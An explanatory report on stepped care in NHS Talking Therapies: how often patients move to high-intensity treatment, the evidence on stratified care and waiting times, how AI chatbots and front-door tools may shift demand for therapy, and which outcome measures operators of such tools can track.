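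## How stepped-care services move people to more intensive treatment

A chatbot that suggests therapy usually leaves the user to find it. In stepped care, the service that provides the first treatment also checks whether it worked and offers the next one if it didn't. NHS Talking Therapies has run this way across England since 2008, so its records show how often people move to more intensive treatment.

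### From assessment to discharge

A chatbot such as Limbic Access may collect a patient's answers before the assessment, but NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, last updated March 2024) says a trained clinician should assess everyone. The clinician identifies the main problem, asks about risk, agrees goals and chooses a treatment with the patient.

Low-intensity treatment is usually guided self-help based on CBT. A specially trained psychological wellbeing practitioner supports the patient for up to eight half-hour sessions. Some people join a group or use computerised CBT instead. High-intensity treatment is up to 20 one-hour sessions with a psychotherapist. People with post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety disorder or more severe depression should start with high-intensity treatment. The service is not designed for people with psychosis,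 bipolar disorder, eating disorders or clear plans to kill themselves, who need specialist teams.

Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and a measure of anxiety, normally the GAD-7, for every session. The service counts someone as a clinical case if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. It treats a change as reliable, meaning too large to put down to the imprecision of the questionnaire, if it is at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. Three official outcomes follow from these numbers:

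- **Recovery:** the patient was a case at the start and scores below both cut-offs at the end.
- **Reliable improvement:** at least one score has fallen by a reliable amount and neither has risen by one.
- **Reliable recovery:** the patient meets both definitions.

Anyone who still scores in the clinical range after low-intensity treatment should be stepped up to at least one full course of high-intensity treatment in the same episode of care. Regular reviews are supposed to catch people who aren't improving before they have had too many sessions of the wrong treatment. Patients can also step down, or leave when they no longer need help. NHS England warns services not to discharge people as soon as their scores fall below the clinical cut-offs, because they also need to learn how to stay well.

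Most psychological services used to measure symptoms only at the start and end of treatment. They overestimated their results because people who left early had no final score and tended to have done worse. NHS Talking Therapies measures symptoms at every session, so it has a last score for 98.5% of people who have a course of treatment.

### One patient's scores

Carol, an invented bus driver of 46, refers herself after a winter of low mood and poor sleep.

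| Point in treatment | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment, week 3 | 14 | 11 | Guided self-help for depression |
| Fourth self-help session, week 12 | 12 | 10 | Review: too little change to be reliable, so her practitioner adjusts the exercises |
| Sixth self-help session, week 14 | 11 | 9 | Still a case, so she joins the waiting list for CBT |
| First CBT session, week 26 | 13 | 10 | Starts again with a new therapist |
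| Eighth CBT session, week 34 | 9 | 8 | Below the cut-off for depression but not for anxiety, so CBT continues |
| Fourteenth CBT session, week 40 | 6 | 5 | Discharged with a plan for preventing relapse |

Self-help alone lowered Carol's PHQ-9 score by 3 points and her GAD-7 score by 2, too little to count as reliable improvement. She felt a little better by week 14, though, and without the questionnaires she and her practitioner might have agreed to end treatment then. Overall, her scores have fallen by 8 and 6 points, so she has reliably recovered.

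If Carol had stopped after her third self-help session, the official statistics would still include her among people who finished a course of treatment, since two sessions are enough, and among those who did not recover.

### How many people move up

NHS Talking Therapies received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, and 1.17 million led to a first appointment that included some treatment or advice (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26*, 2026). About 675,000 people finished a course of treatment, and 50.1% recovered. The rate of reliable recovery, a stricter measure, was slightly lower, at 48.1% of those who finished treatment in June 2026 and were clinical cases when they started (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026*, 2026).

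These headline figures don't show how many people started at low intensity or moved up. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports* gives the example of a patient who has three sessions of guided self-help and then three of CBT, which the standard statistics count as a single course. A separate NHS Digital release counts each course of therapy individually. The manual says national reports also cover movement between steps, but a count of the people who moved up can't show how many others should have.

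The percentages below come from the counts in three studies. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at four services in northern England in which one group received ordinary stepped care. *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways* (Yardley, Davis and colleagues, 2024) traces nearly 58,000 referrals through two services. *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 9,540 patients at four services who had started with one-to-one low-intensity treatment.

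| Study | Patients first assigned to low intensity | Moved up, among those who started low |
|---|---|---|
| Delgadillo and colleagues, stepped-care group | 79% | 10% |
| Yardley and colleagues, larger service | 58% | At most about 15% |
| Thew and colleagues | All, by selection | 31% |

The differences partly reflect who is in each sample. Thew and colleagues left out people with generalised anxiety disorder, who are less likely to need more treatment, and anyone whose low-intensity treatment was online or in a group. Yardley and colleagues suggest that some services may record a step-up as a new referral, because their funding depends partly on the number of assessments. This would make step-up look rarer than it is.

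Even 31% is low for a service in which about half of patients don't recover, because stepped care is meant to move people to more intensive treatment when the first treatment fails. In the stepped-care group of the northern trial, 196 of the 348 patients who started as cases did not reliably recover, and only 107 people in the whole group had any high-intensity treatment. At least 89 patients therefore finished with neither a reliable recovery nor high-intensity treatment. Some had dropped out, as about 31% of the group did, and others may have declined the treatment or come back later.

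Yardley and colleagues found that among the most common routes, more than five times as many patients went directly to high-intensity treatment as moved up to it from something lighter. Most people who get psychotherapy from these two services therefore start with it.

### Waiting for the first treatment and the next

The official waiting time, from referral to the first attended appointment, averaged 21.5 days in 2024–25, according to a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament. That appointment is mainly an assessment, so NHS England acknowledges that the wait for the second one is effectively the wait for treatment. PoliticsHome reports that in 2021–22 people waited an average of 21 days for the first appointment and another 50 for the second, about ten weeks in all. More recent averages for the second wait are hard to find. In August 2026, NHS England advised against using its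 indicator of the average wait between treatments because of a data problem.

Published figures for the second wait also cover only people who had a second session, so they leave out everyone who gave up. At the larger service that Yardley and colleagues studied, 24% of patients assigned to low-intensity treatment and 32% of those assigned to high-intensity treatment left before it began. Those who left had waited longer than those who started. On the high-intensity route, the median total wait was 42 weeks for people who left and 34 weeks for people who began treatment. Long waits may drive people away, but a service may also learn that someone has lost interest only when it offers them a place. Their recorded wait would then be long whatever their reason for leaving.

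At both services, waits on the high-intensity route were about 2.6 times as long as those on the low-intensity route, although the manual says they should not be substantially longer. Someone who steps up may have to wait twice. In the study by Thew and colleagues, patients who had low-intensity and then high-intensity treatment took an average of 269 days to complete both.

Thew and colleagues tried to remove the second wait, before high-intensity treatment. Ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity treatment saw 43 patients throughout their care, adding high-intensity techniques when needed. Treatment lasted 148 days on average and took about four fewer sessions than for similar patients who had stepped up. Reliable recovery was somewhat more common (54% against 45%), but with so few patients this could be due to chance. The study did not randomise patients, and its comparison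 group included only people who had gone on to a second treatment, so their total treatment was likely to be long.

### Stepped care against usual care

Jeitani, Fahey and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of stepped care for mental health disorders*, combined trials from ten earlier reviews. After three to six months, people with depression were 1.52 times as likely to respond to stepped care as to the comparison treatment, usually the care they would have had anyway. If 30 of 100 people responded to usual care, about 46 would respond to stepped care. The advantage was similar after 9 to 12 months, and the pattern was the same for remission.

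The trials behind these averages had widely varying results and defined stepped care differently. Some moved people from self-help to psychotherapy, while others switched them between treatments of similar intensity. One of the ten reviews, by Rivero-Santana and colleagues, found a modest benefit of 0.25 standard deviations after three to six months. The benefit was larger, at 0.34, among people with more severe depression, so there is no sign that they do worse with stepped care than with usual care.

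There is much less evidence on anxiety. Three trials found a benefit of 0.29 standard deviations at the end of treatment. The published one-year result contains a mistake, because the estimate of 0.57 lies outside its confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.53. Among people who were only at risk of depression or anxiety, stepped care had no clear effect on whether they became ill.

An earlier review, *The clinical effectiveness of stepped care systems for depression*, concluded only that stepped care was at least as effective as usual care. How well stepped care compares may depend largely on how good usual care is. *Preliminary results of adapting the stepped care model for depression management*, a study from Vietnam, cites a Dutch trial and a Nigerian trial in which stepped care did no better than the alternative. In the Nigerian trial, the comparison group also received education about depression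 and simple psychotherapy.

Newer trials have tested stepped care online. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Digital Stepped‐Care Program* combined two adapted World Health Organization programmes into a digital sequence for distressed workers in long-term care. Anxiety and depression fell by moderate to large amounts, but quality of life did not improve. These results support the package as a whole, but can't show whether the steps themselves helped. *Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* is a better test of the steps because both groups received online CBT and only one also received stepped care. Depression fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

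The most important question about delay is whether people who start with less intensive treatment end up worse off than similar people who start with more intensive treatment. None of these comparisons tests this, but a feasibility trial in England compared the two groups. A third of the patients who started with less intensive treatment moved to more intensive treatment, and depression scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups (13.4 and 13.6 points). With only 66 patients, the trial could easily have missed an important difference.

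### Assignment by predicted need

Delgadillo and colleagues tested a compromise called stratified care, in which software identifies patients who are unlikely to recover as complex cases, and they start with high-intensity treatment. The software uses LASSO regression to estimate each patient's chance of recovery from their depression, anxiety, daily functioning, personality traits, employment and ethnicity. Other patients start with low-intensity treatment unless they have a condition, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, that always calls for psychotherapy.

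The researchers randomised 30 clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who had seen the software's advice might have applied it to all their patients. Fifteen received the software's recommendation during each assessment and made the final decision with the patient. The other 15 entered the same information but followed the usual guidelines.

| Outcome | Stratified care (583 patients) | Stepped care (368 patients) |
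|---|---|---|
| Had high-intensity treatment | 57% | 29% |
| Dropped out | 31% | 31% |
| Recovered from depression, with reliable improvement | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, complex cases only | 39.4% | 33.8% |
| The same, standard cases only | 58.3% | 48.3% |

Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient. It improved recovery from depression, and the overall difference was statistically significant, but close to the usual threshold. Recovery from anxiety did not clearly differ.

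Delgadillo and colleagues had expected complex cases to gain most from starting at high intensity, but only standard cases showed a clear gain. The complex group was small, so the trial may have missed a real benefit for them. The researchers also raise the possibility that the stratified group did better simply because twice as many of its patients had psychotherapy. In that group, 286 patients started at high intensity but only 160 were complex cases, so at least 126 standard cases started there too. High-intensity treatment also lasts longer, and the researchers measured each person at their last session, so the stratified group had more time to recover.

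The trial is therefore decent evidence that ordinary stepped care gives too few people psychotherapy, but weaker evidence that software can identify who should get it.

Australia has tested similar tools in general practice. In the Link-me programme, patients answer questions on a digital tool that predicts how severe their symptoms will be in three months, helps them set priorities and recommends treatment to match. *Economic evaluation of a Decision Support Tool* reports that their distress fell more over six months than with usual care. A related platform, Target-D, sorts people with depressive symptoms into three groups by how severe their symptoms are likely to be in three months (minimal or mild, moderate, or severe). *Economic evaluation of the Target-D platform* reports that it lowered PHQ-9 scores by 0.16 standard deviations compared with usual care, or about one point if scores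 vary as much as they did in the English trial. Neither trial compared its programme with a service where nearly everyone starts with low-intensity treatment.

### Does starting low delay people who need more?

*A Novel and Integrated Digitally Supported System of Care* describes stepped care as a "fail-first" approach. Someone who needs psychotherapy first has to spend weeks on a treatment that doesn't work. She then joins another queue and may give up while waiting. In the study by Thew and colleagues, 23% of patients who kept one therapist throughout dropped out, compared with 44% of comparable patients in ordinary stepped care. That difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis with more comparison patients.

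Defenders of stepped care reply that starting everyone on high-intensity treatment would delay far more people, because psychotherapists are scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service treats 100 people and that psychotherapy takes 14 hours per person. Starting everyone on psychotherapy would take 1,400 hours of psychotherapists' time. If everyone starts with three hours of guided self-help and 30 people then move up to psychotherapy, psychotherapists work 420 hours and the practitioners who guide the self-help work 300. This leaves psychotherapists 980 hours, enough to treat 70 more people. However, the 30 people who needed psychotherapy from the start get it months late.

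Severity alone does not reliably identify those 30 either. Boyd, Baker and Reilly, who studied an English service, object to the belief that severe and complex problems always require high-intensity treatment, because there is sound evidence for low-intensity treatment. Even among complex cases in the northern trial's stepped-care group, a third recovered from depression.

Both sides of this argument assume that people who don't improve will move to more intensive treatment. If they do, starting with a lighter treatment delays that care by some months, which may be a reasonable trade-off for treating many more people. The English figures suggest that the larger problem is people who never move up. For them, the lighter treatment comes closer to replacing psychotherapy than to delaying it, even though that was never the service's purpose.

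### AI within stepped care and chatbots outside it

These services already use software at several points. Besides front-door tools, they can use algorithms, such as the one in the northern trial, to recommend a step. The low-intensity treatment itself is often digital CBT. NHS Talking Therapies recorded 488,831 sessions of internet-enabled therapy in 2025–26, about 4% fewer than the year before. The fall may not be real, because guidance on recording these sessions changed in January 2026 (NHS England, *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026*, 2026).

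In all of these roles, the software is used within a service staffed by people. For example, according to the manual, a service whose patients fill in questionnaires at home needs a system for noticing a worrying answer and acting on it, even if the patient then misses the appointment.

Someone who talks to ChatGPT about low mood most evenings for three months may get more hours of support than Carol got from guided self-help. But usually no one has recorded how depressed they were at the start, so a lack of progress is easy to miss.

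He also has no equivalent of Carol's sixth session, when her score of 11 meant that self-help had not done enough and the service had to offer something else. A general-purpose chatbot has no planned end to the first treatment and no agreed score at which to try another. If it does suggest a therapist, he has to start with a referral and an assessment, while Carol only had to wait for CBT at a service that already had her records.

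Developers could add parts of stepped care to a chatbot fairly easily. The chatbot could offer the PHQ-9 every two weeks and tell users who still score 10 or more after two months that they probably need a different kind of help. Giving users access to that help would be much harder. English services have the questionnaires, a rule for when to move patients up, and psychotherapists, but only about 10% to 31% of patients who start in low-intensity treatment move to more intensive treatment. A chatbot with only the questionnaires and the rule would therefore probably move a smaller share.

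## What happens when easier access meets limited treatment capacity

Sending more people to look for a therapist puts more of them in therapy only if therapists have free hours. Fewer than 2,000 women took part in the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, so they hardly competed with each other or anyone else for appointments, but a million women would. At the rate in the trial's last survey, a million women would make about 290,000 extra therapy visits a month. If a full-time therapist holds about 100 sessions a month, Mexico would need about 2,900 more full-time therapists.

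If AI support led more people to seek treatment than services could take, waits would lengthen, fees would rise, or services would become stricter about whom they treat. A public service might also give each patient fewer sessions. Higher fees may persuade some part-time therapists to work more, and governments can train new ones, but training takes years and a chatbot can reach millions of people in months.

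### A 15% rise in referrals at a full service

At a hypothetical service, 400 people join the waiting list each month and 400 start treatment. With 800 people on the list, the wait is two months. Then a chatbot begins to recommend the service, and referrals rise by 15%, to 460 a month. Referrals rose by the same percentage after English services adopted Limbic Access, though the chatbot probably caused only part of that increase.

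| Months after the rise | People waiting | Wait for someone joining now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 2.0 months |
| 1 | 860 | 2.2 months |
| 2 | 920 | 2.3 months |
| 3 | 980 | 2.5 months |
| 6 | 1,160 | 2.9 months |
| 12 | 1,520 | 3.8 months |
| 24 | 2,240 | 5.6 months |

Referrals rose only once, but the list grows by 60 people every month. After a year, the wait has nearly doubled.

A real waiting list would eventually stop growing because people give up. Once 60 people a month leave without treatment, the list is stable again, and the service still treats 400 people a month, as it did before the chatbot. If everyone is equally likely to give up, about 52 of those 400 are people the chatbot brought in, and they take the places of about the same number of people who would otherwise have been treated.

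A randomised trial could miss the effect of limited capacity. Suppose half of the people in an area have the chatbot, and each half previously had 200 referrals a month. The chatbot raises referrals in its half to 260, for a total of 460. If 400 places are shared in proportion to referrals, about 226 people with the chatbot start treatment and 174 without it. The trial would find 30% more treatment among people with the chatbot, even though the area as a whole has no more treatment than before. Part of the difference arises because the comparison group drops from 200 places to 174.

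### When AI takes mild cases off the list

Harmless substitution instead reduces the number of people who join the waiting list. Suppose that 80 of the 460 people recover with the help of AI before they ask for a referral. Only 380 then join the list each month, so it shrinks by 20 a month. If this happens from the start, 560 people are waiting after a year, and the wait is 1.4 months. If it begins only after a year of growth, the list takes three years to fall from 1,520 back to 800.

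This assumes that all patients need the same treatment. In stepped care, the 80 people with mild problems might each have had three hours of guided self-help, so their recovery frees 240 hours for the practitioners who provide it. If the 60 people the chatbot brought in each need 14 hours of psychotherapy, they add 840 hours of work for psychotherapists. The wait for psychotherapy then grows even though the overall list is shorter. The Mexican results make this a realistic concern, since therapy attendance rose most among the severely distressed women.

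AI can also save staff time, but probably not enough to make up for this. Assessments were about 13 minutes shorter for patients who had used Limbic Access. Across 460 assessments a month, that would save nearly 100 hours, enough for seven courses of psychotherapy if the same clinicians could provide them.

### Walk-in clinics and doctors by video

Researchers have studied several earlier services that made care easier to get. Most of these services dealt with minor physical illnesses, but researchers could use insurance records to measure what happened to visits to other providers. Nobody has yet measured this for chatbots.

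Retail clinics are walk-in clinics in American pharmacies and shops. *Retail clinic visits for low-acuity conditions increase utilization and spending* (Ashwood, Gaynor and colleagues, 2016) used claims from the insurer Aetna to test whether these clinics replaced more expensive care for eleven minor conditions, such as sinusitis. According to HealthLeaders, the study compared 519,542 people in 22 cities who had used a retail clinic with 861,557 who had not.

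Ashwood and colleagues estimated that 58% of clinic visits were new use, meaning care that people would not otherwise have had. The rest replaced visits elsewhere, 93.1% of them to a doctor's office and 6.9% to an emergency department, according to AJMC's *Surprise! Retail Health Clinics May Increase Healthcare Use, Spending*. So 100 clinic visits meant about 39 fewer office visits and 3 fewer emergency visits. The new use cost $35 per person a year and the substitution saved $21, Harvard Medical School's *Lower Prices, Higher Spending* reports, so spending on these conditions rose by $14, or 21%.

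The study may overstate new use. People go to a clinic because they are ill, and insurance claims don't record illnesses that people treat at home. Clinic users may have had more infections than the comparison group.

A second study, *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2017), looked at companies such as Teladoc, which let patients talk to a doctor by phone or video. It analysed claims for respiratory illnesses from over 300,000 patients between 2011 and 2013. Only 12% of the remote visits replaced a visit to another provider, and the other 88% would not otherwise have happened. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth user.

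Lori Uscher-Pines, one of the researchers, suggested that as care becomes more convenient, people seek it for less serious problems, according to Becker's Hospital Review. New use made up a larger share of telehealth visits than of retail clinic visits, which fits this idea, though the two studies covered different patients and illnesses. A chatbot is more convenient than either, so most conversations with one probably don't replace professional care.

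The increase in total care came from use of the retail clinics and telehealth companies themselves. Visits to doctors' offices fell, so both services substituted for them, and these results are not evidence that easy access leads people to doctors.

### Messages to a doctor

E-visits are secure messages between patients and their own doctors. Many American providers hoped they would free up appointments. *The Impact of e-Visits in Primary Care* (Bavafa, Hitt and Terwiesch, 2016) followed more than 140,000 patients of one large provider between 2008 and 2013.

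The researchers first looked only at patients who used e-visits at some point, comparing those who had started with those who would start later. Office visits seemed to fall by about 10%, as earlier studies had found. But when the researchers included patients who never used e-visits, they found that starting to use them raised office and phone visits by 6% to 7%. Surveys that ask only AI users about their visits could mislead in the same way, because they also leave out nonusers.

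People might also start sending messages because their health is changing. To account for this, Bavafa and colleagues used the number of messages that each patient's doctor exchanged with *other* patients. Patients whose doctors like messaging are more likely to try it, regardless of their own health. With this method, the estimated rise in office visits was six times as large, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could still be 6% or 7%.

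The researchers call this rise a gateway effect. A patient's message may be too vague for the doctor to answer safely, so the doctor asks her to come in. The message may also go straight to the doctor, even though a nurse or receptionist would have dealt with a phone call.

The published version, *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health*, reports that office visits rose by about 6% and that doctors accepted 15% fewer new patients each month after adopting e-visits. Easier access for existing patients therefore made it harder for others to find a doctor. The results for patients' health were mixed.

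### NHS 111 online

NHS 111 is England's phone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. Its online version asks people about their symptoms and recommends a service. *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111* (Simpson, Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used monthly figures from 18 areas to test whether the online version reduced phone calls. The researchers allowed for season, the long-term trend and a one-off change at the launch, then estimated how calls varied with the number of online contacts.

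Calls did not fall as online contacts rose, which suggests that people were not going online instead of phoning. For every 1,000 online contacts, the number of calls that staff assessed changed by +1.3% (95% confidence interval −0.4% to +2.9%). Recommendations from the phone and online services combined rose by about 5% for emergency departments and for primary care, and by 7% for ambulances.

These increases are weak evidence of new demand. Adding a second source of recommendations will raise the total if the first stays just as busy. The service also spread across England so quickly that it left no areas without it for comparison, and two of the three increases were no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for a curved trend over time.

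Many people also don't follow the recommendations. In surveys reported in *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and Simpson, 2021), 31% of online users contacted no health service in the following week, compared with 16% of callers. Some may have been less ill, since online users tend to be younger, but only 8% of 661,987 online sessions in April 2024 ended with advice to look after themselves, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. Turner and colleagues calculated that running both services would cost more than the phone line alone unless at least 38% of phone contacts moved online.

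### Which of these services resemble AI support?

| Service | Connection to established care | Effect on established care | Closest kind of AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail clinics | Usually separate from the patient's doctor | About 42 fewer visits per 100 clinic visits | Therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots |
| Direct-to-consumer telehealth | Usually separate from the patient's doctor | About 12 fewer visits per 100 remote visits | Therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots |
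| E-visits | The patient's own doctor replies | About 6% more office visits | A chatbot that a clinic runs for its own patients |
| NHS 111 online | Part of the NHS | No clear change in calls, more recommendations to use other services | Front-door tools |

The services that treated people separately from their usual doctor replaced some visits, while e-visits with people's own doctors led to more. ChatGPT has no link to a clinic and offers relief as well as advice, so it resembles a retail clinic more than an e-visit. If the same pattern held, general-purpose chatbots would replace some therapy and front-door tools would add to it. But four services are too few to establish a rule, and the Mexican trial is a counterexample, because Mindsurf raised therapy use even though almost no one found a therapist through the app.

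One clinic visit usually deals with a sore throat, which would probably have cleared up anyway, but someone with depression who uses a chatbot in place of a first therapy session may miss a whole course of treatment. A nurse at a retail clinic can also see that a patient is seriously ill and send her to a hospital, while a chatbot receives only what the user types.

Unlike AI support, retail clinics and telehealth also take up professionals' time even when a visit is unnecessary. A million extra chatbot conversations take up no therapist's time unless they change how many people look for a therapist.

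### Who gains and who loses from a longer queue

The people who gain most are those who get treatment they would never have sought without AI. Black and Asian patients were among the groups whose referrals rose most with Limbic Access. If these groups had been missing out on treatment, a chatbot could make access fairer even if the service treats no more people in total. Private therapists can also gain, since they can charge more when demand is high.

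Who loses out depends on how the service orders its waiting list. If it treats people in the order they arrive, someone with severe depression waits behind people with milder problems who heard about the service from a chatbot. If it treats the most severe cases first, people with moderate depression may wait until they get worse. People who can afford a private therapist can avoid the queue either way.

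People who give up waiting aren't necessarily those who need treatment least, since severe depression can make it hard to keep phoning a clinic. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports that in 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111, or about 18%, hung up before they reached an adviser. It also reports finding no earlier research on what happened to such callers. A therapy service that records only the people it treats will likewise have little information about those who gave up waiting.

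Longer waits may also lead more people to use AI, as they did for some users in Mental Health UK's poll. If a chatbot refers people to an overloaded service, many of them may return to the chatbot while they wait.

### Demand for therapists as AI use grows

During the pandemic, much therapy moved to video. Video saves patients a journey, but each session still takes an hour of a therapist's time. BetterHelp, an online therapy service owned by Teladoc, ran into this limit in 2026 after it began to accept health insurance, which makes sessions much cheaper for patients. Insured users rose by over 70% in one quarter, but the company couldn't add therapists to its insurance network fast enough to meet demand, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health trims 2026 revenue forecast amid challenges with BetterHelp insurance shift* (2026).

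Insured BetterHelp users averaged 20% more sessions in their first 90 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc Health reports strong momentum behind BetterHelp insurance shift, CEO says*. If each patient has 20% more sessions, the same therapists can treat about a sixth fewer people.

BetterHelp's total paying users nevertheless fell by 11% in a year, to 346,000, and its revenue fell by 12%. The company says customers paying without insurance left faster than expected because they wanted insured care. Some may have switched to a free chatbot instead, since people who pay full price save the most by doing so, but the company's figures can't show how many did.

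LifeStance, a large American chain of mental health clinics, has grown quickly over the same period. Its visits rose by 14% in 2025 and its number of clinicians by 9%, according to Quiver Quantitative. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier (LifeStance, 2026). The company told investors about growing demand and the same shift towards insurance (MarketBeat, 2026), so it may have gained some patients from therapists who don't accept insurance.

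Insurers' costs show a similar pattern. Use of mental health and addiction care has stayed high since the pandemic, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report*, and Oliver Wyman's *Health insurer margins rebound as membership shrinks* (2026) lists this care among the reasons for high costs in the second quarter of 2026. But costs are a rough guide to how many people are in treatment. PwC's *Medical cost trend* reports that use is still increasing and that AI billing tools are also helping health care providers collect more money per visit.

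These figures make it unlikely that AI has caused a collapse in demand for therapists in the United States, but a smaller effect could easily be missing from them. If 500 people want 400 places and 50 of them settle for ChatGPT, therapists still see 400 people. The number of visits would start to fall only after the queue had gone. A drop in demand would show up much sooner in waiting times and the number of people clinics turn away.

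LifeStance is a somewhat better test because it had appointments to fill. In StatementDog's transcript from February 2026, *LifeStance Health Group Inc (LFST) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, its managers described efforts during 2025 to make better use of the hours that clinicians offered. A large drop in demand should have left more of those hours empty. But the company was also making booking easier and waits shorter, which it says improved attendance, so these changes could have hidden a modest loss of patients to AI.

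In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 psychologists, three in four said their patients had talked about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). Many people both use a chatbot and see a therapist, but psychologists can't report on people who used a chatbot and never made an appointment.

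## What operators should measure

Psychologists can't report on people who never made an appointment, but the companies and health services that operate AI tools can contact them. Operators know who uses their tools and can often tell who seems distressed, but they rarely know whether someone who described months of depression ever saw a therapist.

### Why referral counts and engagement mislead

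Suppose that an operator builds a feature that suggests professional help to users who seem to need it. It identifies 2,000 such users and randomly leaves half of them without the feature, as a hold-out group. These are the invented results after 90 days:

| | With the feature | Hold-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Users in need | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Saw the referral | 890 | 0 |
| Attended care | 70 | 80 |

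Slightly more people got care without the feature than with it, even though the operator could truthfully announce that it had referred 89% of users in need and that 70 of them got care. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the feature may have had no effect, or it may have discouraged a few people from getting care. That wouldn't be surprising, since the survey led by Varadarajan found no clear link between how often chatbots suggested professional help and whether people contacted a professional.

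A referral count also rises when more people use the chatbot, when the detection software raises more false alarms, or when the same person sees the same message every night. It falls when users get better or when the software stops working.

Some operators earn money from referrals. NICE reports that services pay Limbic £4.20 to £6.59 for each referral made through Limbic Access, whether or not the person ever attends. If 37 of every 100 referrals lead to a course of treatment, as in NHS Talking Therapies overall, the service pays about £11 to £18 per course. A service that tracked the cost per course would notice if the extra referrals stopped leading to treatment.

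Engagement is no better as a measure, because women in the Mexican trial kept most of their gains after they stopped using the app. Angelucci and colleagues note that donors and policymakers still often judge digital tools by engagement. They also point out that if most of the benefit comes in the first few weeks, a subscription company that helps people quickly earns less than one that keeps them subscribed.

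### Seven measures

All of these measures require a starting date and a definition of who is in need. Here, a user is in need if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, or if software flags their conversations as showing a similar level of distress. Day 0 is the first day either happens.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Users who attend an appointment with a mental health professional or a doctor about their mental health | Users in need who are not in care on day 0 | 90 days | Long waiting lists lower it even if more people ask for help |
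| Time to care | Total days from day 0 to the first attended appointment | The same users, including those who never attend | 365 days | The problem may have begun years before day 0 |
| Unwell and untreated | Users who still score at least 10 on either questionnaire and have attended no appointment | The same users | 6 months | People who are doing badly may not answer |
| Early exit from care | Users who stop treatment before they and their clinician had planned | Users in treatment on day 0 | 6 months | Many people stop early for other reasons |
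| Missed severe cases | Severely ill users whom the software did not flag | All severely ill users, estimated from random checks | The 14 days before the check | Severe cases are rare, so estimates are imprecise |
| Severity on arrival | Users who score at least 20 on the PHQ-9 at their first appointment | Users who attend a first appointment | Each quarter | It changes when people with milder problems come or stay away |
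| Wait in the receiving service | Total days on the waiting list before the first treatment session | Everyone who joins the list, including those who give up | 6 months from joining | Staffing and referrals from elsewhere also affect it |

Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives a share for five of the measures and an average number of days for the other two.

An operator that averages the time to care only among people who see a professional could wrongly conclude that a feature delays care. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 users see a professional, after 40 days on average. A new feature then gets 15 more users to see one, after 60 days. The average among those who see a professional rises from 40 days to 43, although nobody waited longer. If the operator counts everyone who doesn't see a professional as 365 days without care, the average across all 1,000 users falls from 339 days to 334.

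The share of people who are unwell and untreated helps to distinguish harmful substitution from harmless substitution, which attendance alone can't do. In the example of the 2,000 users, ten fewer people attended care when the feature was available. If those ten recovered without care, the share who were unwell and untreated would be no higher than without the feature. If they were still depressed six months later, that share would be higher.

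Early exit from care is hard to interpret without a comparison group. About 31% of patients dropped out of treatment in both arms of the northern English trial of stratified care, so an operator that found the same rate among its users would have no reason to attribute the dropout to its chatbot. A rate of 36% among users, compared with 31% in a hold-out group, would be a reason for concern. Operators also need to ask at follow-up whether the patient and clinician had agreed to stop, because many courses of therapy end on schedule.

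People who put off treatment may be more ill when they get it, so severity on arrival can be a sign of delay. Operators should report both the number and the share of severely ill arrivals, because the share can rise without anyone arriving later or sicker. If 60 moderately ill and 20 severely ill people normally arrive, and a chatbot helps 20 of the moderately ill recover at home, the share of severe cases rises from 25% to 33% while the number stays at 20.

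Operators should split every measure by how ill people were at the start, whether they had been in treatment before, and how heavily they use the tool. They should also split by age, ethnicity, language and ability to pay, because a feature that works for insured English speakers may not work for others. They should choose the groups in advance, because an operator that tests 20 groups can expect about one statistically significant difference by chance.

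### How well can software detect need?

Some users reveal their distress more openly than others. One person writes a long account of her depression, while another who is just as ill only asks for recipes that take no effort. A novelist may write about suicide every day without being at risk, and some people ask on behalf of a friend. Detection may also work less well in languages or dialects that the developers tested less.

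Changes to the detection software can look like changes in care. An operator might have a million users, of whom 50,000 are in need. The software flags 60% of those in need (30,000 people) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (19,000). If 8% of the flagged users in need and 1% of the wrongly flagged users see a professional within 90 days, that is 5.3% of all flagged users. The operator then makes the software more sensitive to mild distress, and it wrongly flags 4% of the others. The share of flagged users who see a professional falls to 4.1%, although the same people saw one.

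In a randomised comparison, false alarms are equally common in both groups, so they make a real effect harder to detect but don't create a false one. This holds only if the operator identifies people in need before the feature can affect them. Otherwise, a feature that asks users about their mood will uncover distress that goes unnoticed in the hold-out group, and the flagged users in the two groups will differ from the start.

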